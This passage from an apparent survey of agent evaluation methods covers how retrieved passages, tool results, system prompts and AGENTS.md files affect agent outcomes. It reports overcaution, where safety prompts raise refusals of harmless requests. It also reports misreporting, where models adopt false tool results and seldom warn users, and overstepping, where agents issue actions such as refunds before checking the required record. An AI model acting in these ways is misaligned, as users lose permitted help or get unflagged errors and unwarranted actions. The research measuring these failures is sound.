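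(0 + 1)/2 + (0 + 1)/2 + (0 + 2)/5 = 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4

A score above 1.4 means that the passage helped on balance. The rescaling determines how much each difference counts. If deleting a passage makes the agent take one extra turn but leaves the answer unchanged, the passage scores 1.6 and counts as helpful. A passage counts as unhelpful, with a score of 1.35, if deleting it lowers F1 by 0.3 but lets the agent finish one turn sooner.

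For comparison, they measured each passage's static usefulness, which is how much it raised the F1 of a model that saw only the question and that passage. After they excluded runs with a single turn, 23,322 observations remained:

| | Helped the run (above 1.4) | Did not help (1.4 or below) |
|---|---|---|
| Useful on its own | 262 (1.1%) | 508 (2.2%) |
| Not useful on its own | 8,331 (35.7%) | 14,221 (61.0%) |

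The rank correlation between static usefulness and the replay score was −0.026, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues conclude that the two are unrelated. They also conclude that about a third of the passages were "bridge" documents, which helped the agent despite being useless on their own.

### How much the 35.7% shows

Only 3.3% of the passages were useful on their own, while 36.85% helped the run. If the two properties had nothing to do with each other, the expected share of bridge documents would be:

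(1 − 0.033) × 0.3685 = 35.6%

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues make this calculation themselves and acknowledge that the 35.7% mostly restates the lack of correlation.

The lack of correlation is also less surprising because the model that judged static usefulness almost never answered correctly. Its average F1 was 0.017 with a passage and 0.012 without one. The label applied to only 3.3% of passages, so it couldn't correlate strongly with a score that varies across all of them. Even if those had been exactly the passages with the highest replay scores, the rank correlation would have been only about 0.31.

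A second comparison avoids this problem by using the BM25 and reranker scores instead. It covers 9,600 observations where both scores were high (27%) or both were low (73%). Deleting the passage hurt the run in 36.7% of the high-scoring cases and 37.3% of the low-scoring ones. This is better evidence that retrieval scores don't identify the passages an agent needs. But every passage had already ranked in the top ten of 50, so the comparison doesn't show whether lower-ranked passages would have been just as helpful.

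The bridge category is also broader than the Hawaii example suggests, since it doesn't require a passage to supply a name. The example itself is uncertain, because the paper also describes the agent as learning at the first step that Lingle was Hawaii's first Republican governor since 1962. If so, another passage supplied both her name and her party, and deleting the first passage may have changed little. The paper doesn't give that passage's replay score.

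### Whether a placebo edit would have changed the runs

On average, deleting a passage made almost no difference. F1 rose by 0.02, the next query's nDCG rose by 0.05, and the run took 0.13 more turns. The mean replay score was 1.391, slightly below the no-effect point. But individual answers often changed a great deal. The standard deviation of the answer change was 0.41.

Some passages may have helped the agent while others misled it. But random variation would also produce large changes in both directions that average to nearly zero. A placebo edit or reruns of unchanged contexts could distinguish these explanations, but Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report neither.

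The paper sets the temperature to zero and argues that any remaining variation should not affect conclusions based on so many observations. That is reasonable for the average effect, but not for the share of passages above 1.4. Random variation puts some passages above that threshold even though they have no effect, and more observations don't correct the error. Random variation also pulls the correlation toward zero. Both errors bias the results toward the paper's conclusions.

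Reruns of coding agents suggest that results could vary substantially from run to run. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail across two runs at temperature zero, although nothing relevant had changed. *ReFold* (2026) reran seven configurations on the same 50 tasks, and in six of them the reruns gained 2 to 5 tasks and lost 2 to 7. Coding agents usually take many more steps than an agent limited to four searches, so these rates may not apply to *Bridge Evidence*.

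A suitable placebo would replace one irrelevant passage with another of the same length. The share of these placebos that scored above 1.4 would show how many bridge documents to expect by chance. *IG-Search* (2026) gives a reason to replace passages rather than delete them. It trains a search agent by estimating how much each search helped. The agent averaged 43.0% when the estimate compared the search results with random documents, but 40.3% when it compared them with an empty context. The paper attributes the difference to the change in context length.

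### Replays that measure more reliably

*Bridge Evidence* scores each passage from a single pair of runs, so repeating the runs would also help. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) return an agent to a saved point, run both its chosen action and an alternative, and let the same model finish each run. They note that one pair of runs is a noisy measurement and that only the average over many pairs recovers the effect.

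Replays can still provide useful information when combined. Meng and colleagues used them to train a 7-billion-parameter agent, which gave a correct answer with complete evidence for 56.7% of HotpotQA questions, 4.2 percentage points more than an agent trained by another method with the same access to replays. They evaluated decisions about what to do next, not individual passages.

A replay also needs a fixed collection of documents. *DR Tulu* (2025) reports that a live search engine returned noticeably different results for the same query within a short interval, and that the difference was larger after a week. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) ran an identical prompt ten times through one commercial agent. The median overlap between two runs was about 12% for the names mentioned and 1% for the pages cited. In such a system, deleting a page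 and replaying the search once would reveal almost nothing about that page's influence.

*LOTAPO* (2026) avoids replays by replacing a search and its results with a marker, then measuring the probability of the correct answer. This takes much less computation, but the later searches stay in the context. In the Hawaii example, the second query would still contain Lingle's name, so the method would miss much of the influence of the search that supplied it.

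### Names carried into the next query

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also tested their explanation that bridge documents work by supplying names. Across 227,139 observations, the agent's next query contained 6.1% of the names concentrated in the relevant passages, compared with 1.5% of the names that appeared only in irrelevant ones. When they counted partial matches, the rates were 14.4% and 8.2%.

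The difference is consistent with the explanation but could have other causes. The paper describes no step that excludes names already in the question. A name in the question, such as "Hawaii", is likely to appear both in relevant passages and in the next query, whatever the agent has read.

Bridge documents did not stand out either. The next query contained 3.2% of the names in bridge documents, compared with 4.5% of the names in passages that were unhelpful by both measures. This comparison used a stricter replay score cutoff of 1.6. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues suggest that the many generic names in bridge documents hide the few important ones, but they treat the link between bridge documents and carried names as unproven.

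Stronger agents may also depend less on retrieved names. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced the search queries of several recent models and found that, for each model, more than half were based on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning.

### Replacing the retriever

Experiments that replace the whole retriever show that better retrieval scores do matter for search agents, even though the results of *Bridge Evidence* might seem to imply that they don't.

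*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 830 difficult questions with a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. For each question, annotators marked an average of 6.1 "evidence" documents, which are needed to work out the answer, and 2.9 "gold" documents, which contain it. A document can therefore count toward recall even if it only supplies a necessary name. Each search returned the first 512 tokens of five documents.

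GPT-5 answered 55.9% of questions correctly with BM25 and 70.1% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a dense retriever. With the dense retriever, it made slightly fewer searches (21.7 per question instead of 23.2) and found a larger share of the evidence documents (79.0% instead of 61.7%). Because the model, questions and documents stayed the same, this is good evidence that the retriever caused the improvement. Every other model tested with both retrievers also improved.

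The documents an agent finds also depend on the queries it writes. When Chen and colleagues used the full question as the query, BM25's top five results contained only 1.2% of the evidence documents. GPT-5 found far more with the same retriever by searching repeatedly with its own queries.

Those queries can be hard to interpret out of context. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AgentIR*, describe an agent that searched for "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric". An ordinary dense retriever took this as a search for video game studios. The agent's reasoning just before the query made clear that it was looking for a musician. The AgentIR retriever reads this reasoning along with the query, and it was the best retriever for all three agents tested on BrowseComp-Plus:

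| Agent | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | AgentIR-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | 34.0% | 50.7% | 66.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36.0% | 49.5% | 67.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 33.3% | 50.2% | 64.7% |

Both the reasoning and the training improved the score. Tongyi-DeepResearch scored 48.7% with the smaller retriever that AgentIR is based on. Adding the reasoning without further training raised this to 55.5%, training without the reasoning raised it to 59.4%, and using both raised it to 66.3%. The training labels came from a model that ranked documents by their relevance to the current query, taking the overall question and its answer into account. Document scores can therefore be useful for building a retriever, particularly if they reflect what the agent needs at each step.

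### Whether keyword search is enough

A capable agent might compensate for a simple retriever by writing better queries. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) tested BM25 with newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. They adjusted BM25's settings for long documents and let the agent browse up to 1,000 results per query and open any document. GPT-5.5 answered 83.1% of questions correctly.

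GPT-5 scored 74.6% in this system. When Hsu and colleagues regraded its earlier answers with their own judge, it scored 58.3% with BM25 and 73.0% with the dense retriever. Keyword search can therefore support high accuracy, and the earlier BM25 results understated its potential. But Hsu and colleagues changed the agent's tools, prompt and time limit as well as the retriever's settings. They also didn't test a dense retriever in the new system, so the results don't show whether one would have done better.

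They also found that retriever quality still matters to a strong agent. With GPT-5.4 on 100 questions, the adjusted BM25 settings raised accuracy from 64% to 82%. They chose these settings using a sample of questions from the same benchmark, so the gain may be slightly smaller elsewhere.

Other recent systems also get good results without a dense retriever. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), an agent using the small GPT-5.4 nano model searched the document files directly and answered 62.9% of the questions. However, Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) report in *CORE* that combining dense search, reranking and short excerpts outperformed two other search systems with GPT-5.4. They also let the agent request more text around an excerpt, because an excerpt can mention a name whose details are elsewhere in the document.

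In experiments by Hsu and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5's searches returned more of the evidence documents than Claude Opus 4.7's (94.1% compared with 81.2%), but Haiku answered fewer questions correctly (54.8% compared with 69.8%). The figures for returned documents include results so far down the list that the agents never saw them. But Haiku also saw excerpts from more of the evidence documents than Opus did (58.2% compared with 43.3%), so the difference in accuracy must come partly from how the models used what they read.

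### Why better retrieval can help when document scores fail

Recall can be a good guide to accuracy when agents use the same retriever and see only a few results per search. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared six agents under these conditions on BrowseComp-Plus. The agents' accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with their recall, measured as the share of evidence documents found within 25 searches.

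On 366 questions, some agents found a gold document and others did not. The agents that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. Finding the document may not explain the whole gap, because an agent that already suspects the answer can search for it and find a document that confirms it.

Removing the documents provides more direct evidence. *LiveBrowseComp* deleted every evidence and gold document from the BrowseComp-Plus collection and gave six models four attempts at each question. On average, the models answered 6.2% of questions correctly at least once, compared with 26.1% when they couldn't search. Supporting documents are important as a group, and searching without them can lead agents away from answers they already know.

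Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that 77% to 94% of searches produced no new evidence, even counting any documents the agent opened afterward.

Suppose a question requires an agent to find two passages in sequence, one that supplies a name and one that gives the answer. The agent makes two searches and reads ten passages each time. If its retriever finds each necessary passage with probability 0.6, the agent succeeds 36% of the time. A better retriever that raises this probability to 0.8 increases the success rate to 64%. Anyone comparing the two retrievers over hundreds of questions would see the difference.

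In a successful run, only two of the 20 passages matter. Deleting either one lowers the answer's score from 1 to 0, but the average drop across all 20 deletions is 0.1. Testing each passage on its own identifies the one with the answer but not the one with the name. Retrieval scores may not identify the decisive passages either, because most of the 20 are on the right subject.

An average effect near zero, like the one in *Bridge Evidence*, is therefore possible even if a few passages are decisive. It is harder to explain if a third of the passages are essential, unless others do about as much harm as those do good.

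A passage's influence also depends on what the agent already knows. The passage that names Lingle is decisive at first but redundant once the agent has her name. *ITER* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54.9% of the documents agents opened appeared again in later search results, often at the top. In a setup that listed repeated results separately, 26.7% of the useful documents agents opened were ones they had passed over in an earlier search.

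The ITER retriever takes into account the overall question, the agent's reasoning and its earlier queries. With Tongyi-DeepResearch on BrowseComp-Plus, it reached 49.2% accuracy, compared with 45.3% for a version that used only the current query.

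## Tool outputs

A tool result affects an answer through a chain of four steps. The model chooses a tool, calls it with particular arguments, reads the result, and acts on it. Most tool scores cover only the first two steps:

| Step | Typical score | What a perfect score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | Tool selection accuracy | Whether the model needed a tool |
| Calling it | Argument accuracy, error rate | Whether the model read the result |
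| Reading the result | Share of runs in which the right value reached the model | Whether the value changed the answer |
| Acting on it | Task success | Whether success depended on the tool |

Suppose a customer asks an assistant to refund a duplicate charge. The assistant looks up the right charge with the right arguments, then issues the refund even though the record shows that the charge is not a duplicate. The lookup would still get a perfect score. A tool result can also influence an agent's later calls, as search results did in the previous section, but most of the experiments in this section measure the effect on the final answer or action.

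### Calls the model did not need

Some agents answer questions about pictures by writing code that crops, enlarges or measures them. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to name the material of a glove in a street-food photo. Its code only reloaded the same photo, and a model without tools answered correctly on its first try.

To find out how common this is, they ran two agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, with their tools and again with a prompt that forbade code. The questions covered photos, text recognition, charts and mathematics. These are the results for the questions on which each agent called a tool:

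| | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without tools | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Wrong with and without tools | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Right only with tools | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Right only without tools | 9.4% | 4.0% |

The tools repaired about as many answers as they spoiled. Some of the changes in both directions are probably random variation between runs.

Guo and colleagues also trained a separate model on data from the same source, but without tool calls. At least one of this model and DeepEyesV2 without tools could also solve 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools available. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%. These percentages are weaker evidence than the table because each problem had two chances to be solved without tools, and because they include problems on which the agent never called a tool. Thyme called a tool on only 804 questions, compared with 28,144 for DeepEyesV2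 on the same test sets, so nearly all the answers behind Thyme's 96.0% involved no tool.

Two further controls test the agent's code and its output separately, one by blanking out the output but keeping the code, and the other by removing the code but keeping the output. On a set of chart questions, DeepEyesV2 scored 88.1% normally, 87.1% without the output and 80.2% without the code. Writing the code seems to have helped more than seeing its output, perhaps because the code also serves as a written plan.

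A second model judged that some tool outputs were new, correct and used in the answer. DeepEyesV2 could solve 59.7% of the problems with such outputs without tools, so the outputs may have been necessary for the other 40% or so.

### Replacing the returned images

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, used three controls to test models that zoom in on parts of a picture:

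- Removing the tool measures the total effect of having it, including the extra steps and text that come with each call.
- Replacing every returned image with a same-shaped crop from elsewhere in the picture tests whether the model depends on what the tool returns. The effect includes the model's reactions, such as trying again.
- Replacing a single image, while keeping the request and everything before it fixed, isolates the immediate effect of that image's content.

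The first two controls gave very different results on V\*, a test of finding small details in large photos:

| Model | With tools | No tools | All images replaced | Replaced runs that hit the call limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Thyme | 83.2% | 80.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1% | 84.2% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8% | 82.3% | 23.6% | 84.8% |

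DeepEyes did equally well whatever its tool returned. Mini-o3 lost 5.5 points without the tool but 64.2 points with the wrong images. It often detected that an image did not match its request and repeated the call until it reached the call limit. Forcing an answer at the limit recovered only part of the loss. The 5.5-point loss is therefore a better estimate of how much the tool helps Mini-o3, because the 64.2-point loss includes the harm done by the wrong images.

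For the single-image control, Wang and colleagues read the model's probabilities for the answer options directly after the image:

Gap = P(correct option) − P(most likely wrong option)

Visual evidence gain = gap after the real image − gap after the replacement

The average gain was 0.05 for DeepEyes, 0.06 for Mini-o3 and 0.20 for Qwen3-VL-8B. For DeepEyes, 81% of calls had a gain within 0.01 of zero. The DeepEyes gap widened by 0.41 after a real image, but also by 0.36 after an irrelevant one. Comparing the model before and after each call would therefore have overstated the images' effect, since they did not cause most of the improvement.

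Wang and colleagues conclude that most of the accuracy gain from tools comes from a minority of runs they call "calibrated". In Qwen3-VL-8B, these made up 20.9% of runs and contributed 7.6 points, more than the overall gain of 6.9. But the sorting rule partly guarantees this result because it uses the correct answer. The calibrated group excludes runs in which the model already strongly favored the correct option and runs in which no image moved the model toward that option by at least 0.01, which leaves runs in which the tool could improve the answer and appeared to do so.

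### Results the model did not open

Some tasks require a tool, unlike many of these picture questions. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) gave models 158 multiple-choice questions about water chemistry and a simulator that could calculate the answers. Without the simulator, no model scored above 46.2%.

The simulator writes a long report. In one condition, the software pasted the report into the model's context. In another, it saved the report as a file and gave the model a table of contents, as many agent systems do to save space. The simulator always gives the same output for the same input, so Zhang and colleagues could rerun the agents' 11,007 calls and find where each answer went wrong:

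Build = runs that computed the correct value ÷ all runs

Exposure = runs in which the model saw that value ÷ runs that computed it

Closure = runs with a correct answer ÷ runs in which the model saw the value

Multiplying the three gives the share of runs that computed the value, saw it and answered correctly. For GPT-5.2 on the questions with numerical answers:

| | Report in context | Report as a file | File, with an instruction to use the report |
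|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 65.0% | 62.5% | 63.1% |
| Exposure | 96.6% | 90.7% | 95.4% |
| Closure | 95.3% | 82.4% | 98.8% |
| Product | 59.8% | 46.7% | 59.5% |

Most of the loss came after the tool had run. When the report was in a file, GPT-5.2 did not open it in 60% of runs. It usually read a second file instead, one it had told the simulator to write, which gave the same values with more digits. In one example, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the second file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 truncated the longer number to 2.750, which was one of the wrong options.

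Telling the models to answer from the report helped, but telling them to round correctly did not, so the problem was mainly which file they read.

To rule out differences in the calls, Zhang and colleagues stopped 131 of GPT-5.2's runs after the first successful simulation and continued each run with the report delivered in each form. The file version lowered accuracy by 9.4 points, with a 95% interval of 4.6 to 14.5. Any score for the calls made before the stop would be identical in both versions.

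Final accuracy can also hide the problem. GPT-5.4 did not open the report in 42% of runs, but its accuracy showed no detectable net loss, partly because it computed the correct value more often when the report was in a file. Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped the report in only about a tenth of runs. The harm also depends on the task, since these answer options often differed only in the last digit. If a task accepted either level of precision, reading the second file might do no harm.

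### Acting without the evidence

An agent that issues refunds or changes records can do damage by acting before it has the facts. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Evidence to Action* with an ablation on 43 tasks that each called for one action. They made a decisive record unavailable and kept the request and the tools the same. The agents used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash.

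Withholding the record lowered the probability of acting by 37.2 to 45.2 percentage points, so the record had a causal influence. Without it, the agents still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of completed cases. In 65 of the 66 runs where an agent acted without the record, the agent called the tool that should have supplied it, although some of those calls may have come after the action.

In 22 of the tasks, Lin and colleagues instead changed the record to rule the action out, which lowered the probability of acting by 54.5 to 70.0 points. A result that rules out an action may therefore restrain an agent more than a missing result does, though the two figures cover different sets of tasks.

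Agents became more cautious when the requester said that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. They acted in 6 to 10 of 43 cases, down from 20 to 23. The claim may have drawn their attention to the missing record, or they may have distrusted the claim because it conflicted with the tool outputs.

A test of judgment alone would not reveal these failures. On one set of single-action tasks, three agents were right at least 95% of the time when they only had to decide whether a proposed action should go ahead, but they succeeded at most 52% of the time when they had to investigate and act themselves.

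A score for gathering evidence would be more informative. Across ten combinations of model and agent software, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, agents acted before gathering the required evidence in 37% to 67% of the runs where they attempted an action. When agents gathered the evidence first, nine of the ten combinations carried out the action correctly at least 93% of the time. Some of this success could arise because evidence is easier to gather in simpler tasks.

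### Trusting a wrong result

A model can also rely too much on a result it has read. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models altered results from three tools: a web search, a second model that summarized documents, and a program that ran code. They measured how often the false content appeared in the final answer, both overall and for items the model got right without the tool:

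| Tool | All items | Items the model got right unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summarizing model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II when given altered search results. On a subset of the search questions, four newer and larger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, adopted about half of the false answers.

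Trusting a tool is often sensible because programs are normally better at arithmetic than unaided language models, though a model that does so will sometimes repeat a rare error. However, many of the altered results were suspicious. Half of the altered calculations had the wrong sign, and the size of the error ranged from 1% to a factor of two. The models were more likely to adopt a result when its sign was right, and they then used about half of the false results even on problems they could solve themselves.

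Two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of the runs in which they then gave the false result of a calculation. But across search and code, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted false content warned the user. This resembles the earlier finding that a model can acknowledge an influence in its reasoning but omit it from its final statement.

Six models adopted a false calculation 40.2% of the time when it came from the code tool, but 1.8% when the user supplied the same output. With search results and summaries, the difference was at most about two percentage points. Yang and colleagues note that the conditions also differed in whether the model had access to tools, so the source label alone may not explain the gap. The form of delivery may have changed whether the models checked the output, whereas in the chemistry experiment it changed which output they read.

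A score that counts only how often a model adopts false results would reward a model for ignoring its tools, so an evaluator also has to measure accuracy when the tools are right. An instruction to compare results with prior knowledge lowered the adoption of false search results from 75.4% to 67.6%, but also lowered accuracy with correct results from 94.2% to 90.9%. An instruction to verify conflicting results with more tool calls lowered adoption less, to 70.0%, but left accuracy unchanged. For code, the verification instruction lowered adoption from 40.2% to 30.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

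### What tool-call errors predict

Scores for the tool calls themselves are still informative. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 model configurations on 108 tasks spanning 32 applications, such as email, calendars and online shops. A script checked whether each task ended in the correct state. The best model at the time, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, had a success rate of 38.6%.

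For most models, runs with tool-call errors succeeded less often than runs without them. An error is therefore a useful warning sign, but it does not necessarily cause the failure. Difficult tasks may lead to both more errors and more failures, even if the agent recovers from every error.

Across models, however, Li and colleagues found no significant correlation between success rate and how often tool calls failed during execution. They suggest that error messages can help by showing the model how a tool works. A model that gives up early also has fewer opportunities to make an error. But with 17 configurations, a correlation must reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Calls to tools that do not exist seemed more harmful, and the leading models made few of them.

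An error rate can therefore help a developer decide which of one model's runs to inspect, but it is a poor basis for choosing between models. It also misses most of the failures described above, because in those the call worked and the problem came before or after it.

### Randomly reviewing tool calls

A developer may also want to know which calls are worth checking before they run. Comparing reviewed with unreviewed calls in ordinary use could be misleading, because people tend to review the risky ones. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, avoid this by assigning reviews at random. Each tool call an agent proposes has a 50% chance of going to a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, which can approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the user. The agent then continues with the task.

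The simplest estimate for one type of call is the average task score after reviewed calls minus the average after unreviewed ones. To reduce noise, Sawarni and colleagues also predict the task score from everything that happened before the call. If m₁ and m₀ are the predictions with and without a review, and Y is the actual score, each call contributes:

Reviewed: m₁ − m₀ + 2(Y − m₁)

Not reviewed: m₁ − m₀ − 2(Y − m₀)

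The factor of 2 is one divided by the probability of each assignment. Suppose the predicted chance of success is 0.6 with a review and 0.5 without one. A reviewed call contributes 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 if the task succeeds and 0.1 − 1.2 = −1.1 if it fails. Individual values are very noisy, but their average estimates the effect of a review. Since the probability of a review is known, poor predictions make the estimate less precise but do not bias it.

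One run can provide many such comparisons without replays. The estimate includes the effects of a review on later steps, but it assumes that later calls also have a 50% chance of a review. Estimating the effect of a single review with none afterward requires further assumptions about how effects vary with the agent's history.

Reviewing tool calls helped much more for some types of call than for others. In ToolSandbox, a simulated phone, reviewing a GPT-5 nano agent's calls raised the task score by 1.8 points across all time and calculation calls (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). For calls that convert a date and time into a timestamp, the gain was 6.9 points (95% interval 1.2 to 12.6). In a customer-service test, reviewing Claude Haiku 5.5's calls to look up information had almost no effect on average, but reviewing its lookups of account details helped.

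The timestamp result is a reason to investigate further, not a firm finding. Sawarni and colleagues analyzed 49 overlapping groups of calls and did not correct for the number of comparisons. The result's p-value of about 0.02 would not be significant after a standard correction.

Some of the estimates from the customer-service test were checked directly by running GPT-5 nano under nine rules, each reviewing only one type of call, and comparing the results with runs without reviews. All nine rules raised the success rate, and eight of the gains fell within the intervals estimated from the randomized data. Both agents used relatively small models, so stronger agents might benefit less.

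The effect of reviewing an agent's tool calls also differs from the causal influence of the tool's results. If an agent always calls a tool correctly, reviewing those calls cannot help, even if every answer depends on what the tool returns. A large benefit from reviews shows that the agent's calls need correction and that this reviewer can correct them.

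## System prompts and instruction files

Whether a model obeys its system prompt is a component score. Developers often judge the prompt by this score, but it can be perfect even if the instruction improves nothing. Suppose a bank tells its assistant to ask for proof of income before discussing any loan. The assistant asks every time but approves and rejects the same applicants as before. The instruction has a large causal influence on the conversation but none on the loan decisions it was meant to improve.

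### Refusing more and judging better

An instruction to refuse harmful requests can work in two ways. The model may get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may simply refuse more of both. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgment, separates the two. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones:

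Sensitivity: d' = z(H) − z(F)

Bias: c = −(z(H) + z(F)) ÷ 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d' means the model separates the two kinds of request better, and a lower c means it refuses more readily.

In this invented case, a developer adds a stern safety instruction:

| | Before | After |
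|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 84% | 98% |
| Harmless requests refused | 16% | 50% |
| Sensitivity d' | 1.99 | 2.05 |
| Bias c | 0 | −1.03 |
| Right decisions on 100 requests of each kind | 168 | 148 |

A compliance test containing only harmful requests would show a 14-point gain, even though the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones about as well as before and makes 20 more mistakes.

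Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, looked for this pattern in 13 models. They wrote 72 system prompts, which combined eight priorities (such as refusing, answering directly or asking for clarification) with three levels of detail and three wordings. They also ran the models without a system prompt. More detailed prompts made the models more willing to refuse, but the small differences in sensitivity were not statistically significant:

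| Level of detail | d' | c |
|---|---|---|
| States the priority | 2.36 | 0.506 |
| Adds conditions for applying it | 2.35 | 0.435 |
| Adds a default for unclear cases | 2.41 | 0.363 |

Converted back into shares, the first row means that the model refuses about 75% of harmful requests and 4.6% of harmless ones, and the last row means that it refuses about 80% and 5.8%. The shift is much smaller than in the invented case, but harmless requests are usually far more common than harmful ones. If 100 of 10,000 requests were harmful, the model would refuse about 5 more harmful requests and 120 more harmless ones. The harmless requests in the test were chosen to look sensitive, so the increase in harmless requests refused would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

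The choice of priority also affected bias (c) more than sensitivity (d'). After accounting for the model and the level of detail, it explained 28.6% of the remaining variation in c and 8.0% in d'. Three of the 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered only 28 to 30 requests each. The gap was wider among the ten open models, which answered 850, at 36.0% for c and 6.3% for d'. All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt put refusing first than when it put answering first.

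A model can follow a prompt without showing better judgment. Prompts that asked for clarification raised the share of responses with a clarifying question from 32.3% to 47.4%, but sensitivity was lower with these prompts (2.28) than with prompts to answer directly (2.46). Part of that difference may come from the scoring, which counts a clarifying question about a harmful request as a failure to refuse. The automatic judge's labels are also imperfect, since a human rater agreed with them on only 72 of 105 responses.

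The main analysis leaves out runs without a system prompt, so it shows what happens when a developer replaces one prompt with another but provides less evidence about the effect of having a prompt at all.

### Following AGENTS.md and solving the task

Many software projects include a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which gives coding agents an overview of the project, commands to run and conventions to follow. The agent's software usually loads this file into the context at the start of each session. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured whether agents followed these files and whether the files helped them solve tasks.

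They tested four combinations of model and agent software on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such a file. Each agent worked with the developers' file, with a file it had generated itself, and with no file. They also tested generated files on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an older set of programming problems.

The agents followed the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. Projects that mention uv are probably also the ones that use it, which may explain some of this gap. But agents also used project-specific tools more when the researchers added a file to the same tasks, so the files did influence which tools they used.

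The effect on success was much smaller:

| File | Change in success rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Written by developers, 138 tasks | +2.4% | 0.21 |
| Generated, 138 tasks | −2.0% | 0.37 |
| Generated, SWE-bench Lite | −0.5% | 0.87 |

Generated files also raised the cost of a task by 20% to 23% on average, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%. With a file, agents ran more tests and read more of the code. The project overviews didn't help agents find the right place to work, since agents still took about as many steps, or more, to reach a file that needed changing.

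The experiment could have missed a modest benefit from developers' files, because each agent attempted each task only once per condition. It may also understate what the files can do. A model had rewritten the 138 task descriptions to include detailed specifications, which could have given agents information they would otherwise need from the file. The outcome was whether the code passed its tests, which don't measure other benefits, such as getting an agent to follow the team's naming conventions.

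Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no clear effect on success, in a smaller experiment with three runs per task and condition:

| Agent | No file | Full file in context | Topic files to open on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (15 tasks) | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex (17 tasks) | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

These figures don't rule out a large effect. By Khatri's own calculation, a study of this size would detect a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. Agents solved most tasks either every time or never, which left few results that a file could change. The tasks with mixed results also differed between the two agents, so tasks chosen to be informative for one may be uninformative for the other.

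Khatri attributes the near misses to a lack of skill rather than missing information. In one case, the task required code that refreshed login tokens in advance, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri's explanation is plausible for the files tested, which contained general guidance. A file that stated the exact requirement might have changed the result, but Khatri leaves that question open.

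An instruction can be worth following even if it only saves time. One instruction file warned that the project's full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it, and the average attempt was 23% shorter with the file. The comparison of test runs covers only four tasks, and in one of them Claude Code ran the suite slightly more often with the file, so the result justifies a larger test but isn't firm.

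### Moving a user's identity into the system prompt

System prompts can also change answers when nobody intends them to. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) told six commercial models that the user belonged to one of 50 demographic groups, in either the system prompt or the user's message. The models then described all 50 groups, and a classifier scored how negative each description was.

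For each group described, the researchers took the difference between the most and least negative scores across the different users, then averaged these differences. A high result means that the description depends strongly on who is asking. This table shows how much higher the result was with the identity in the system prompt:

| Company | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o) | −0.003 | 0.127 |
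| Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet) | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, Pro) | 0.062 | 0.197 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who preserve inequality and exploitation when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but as pragmatists who draw on ideas from both sides when the user stated the same identity.

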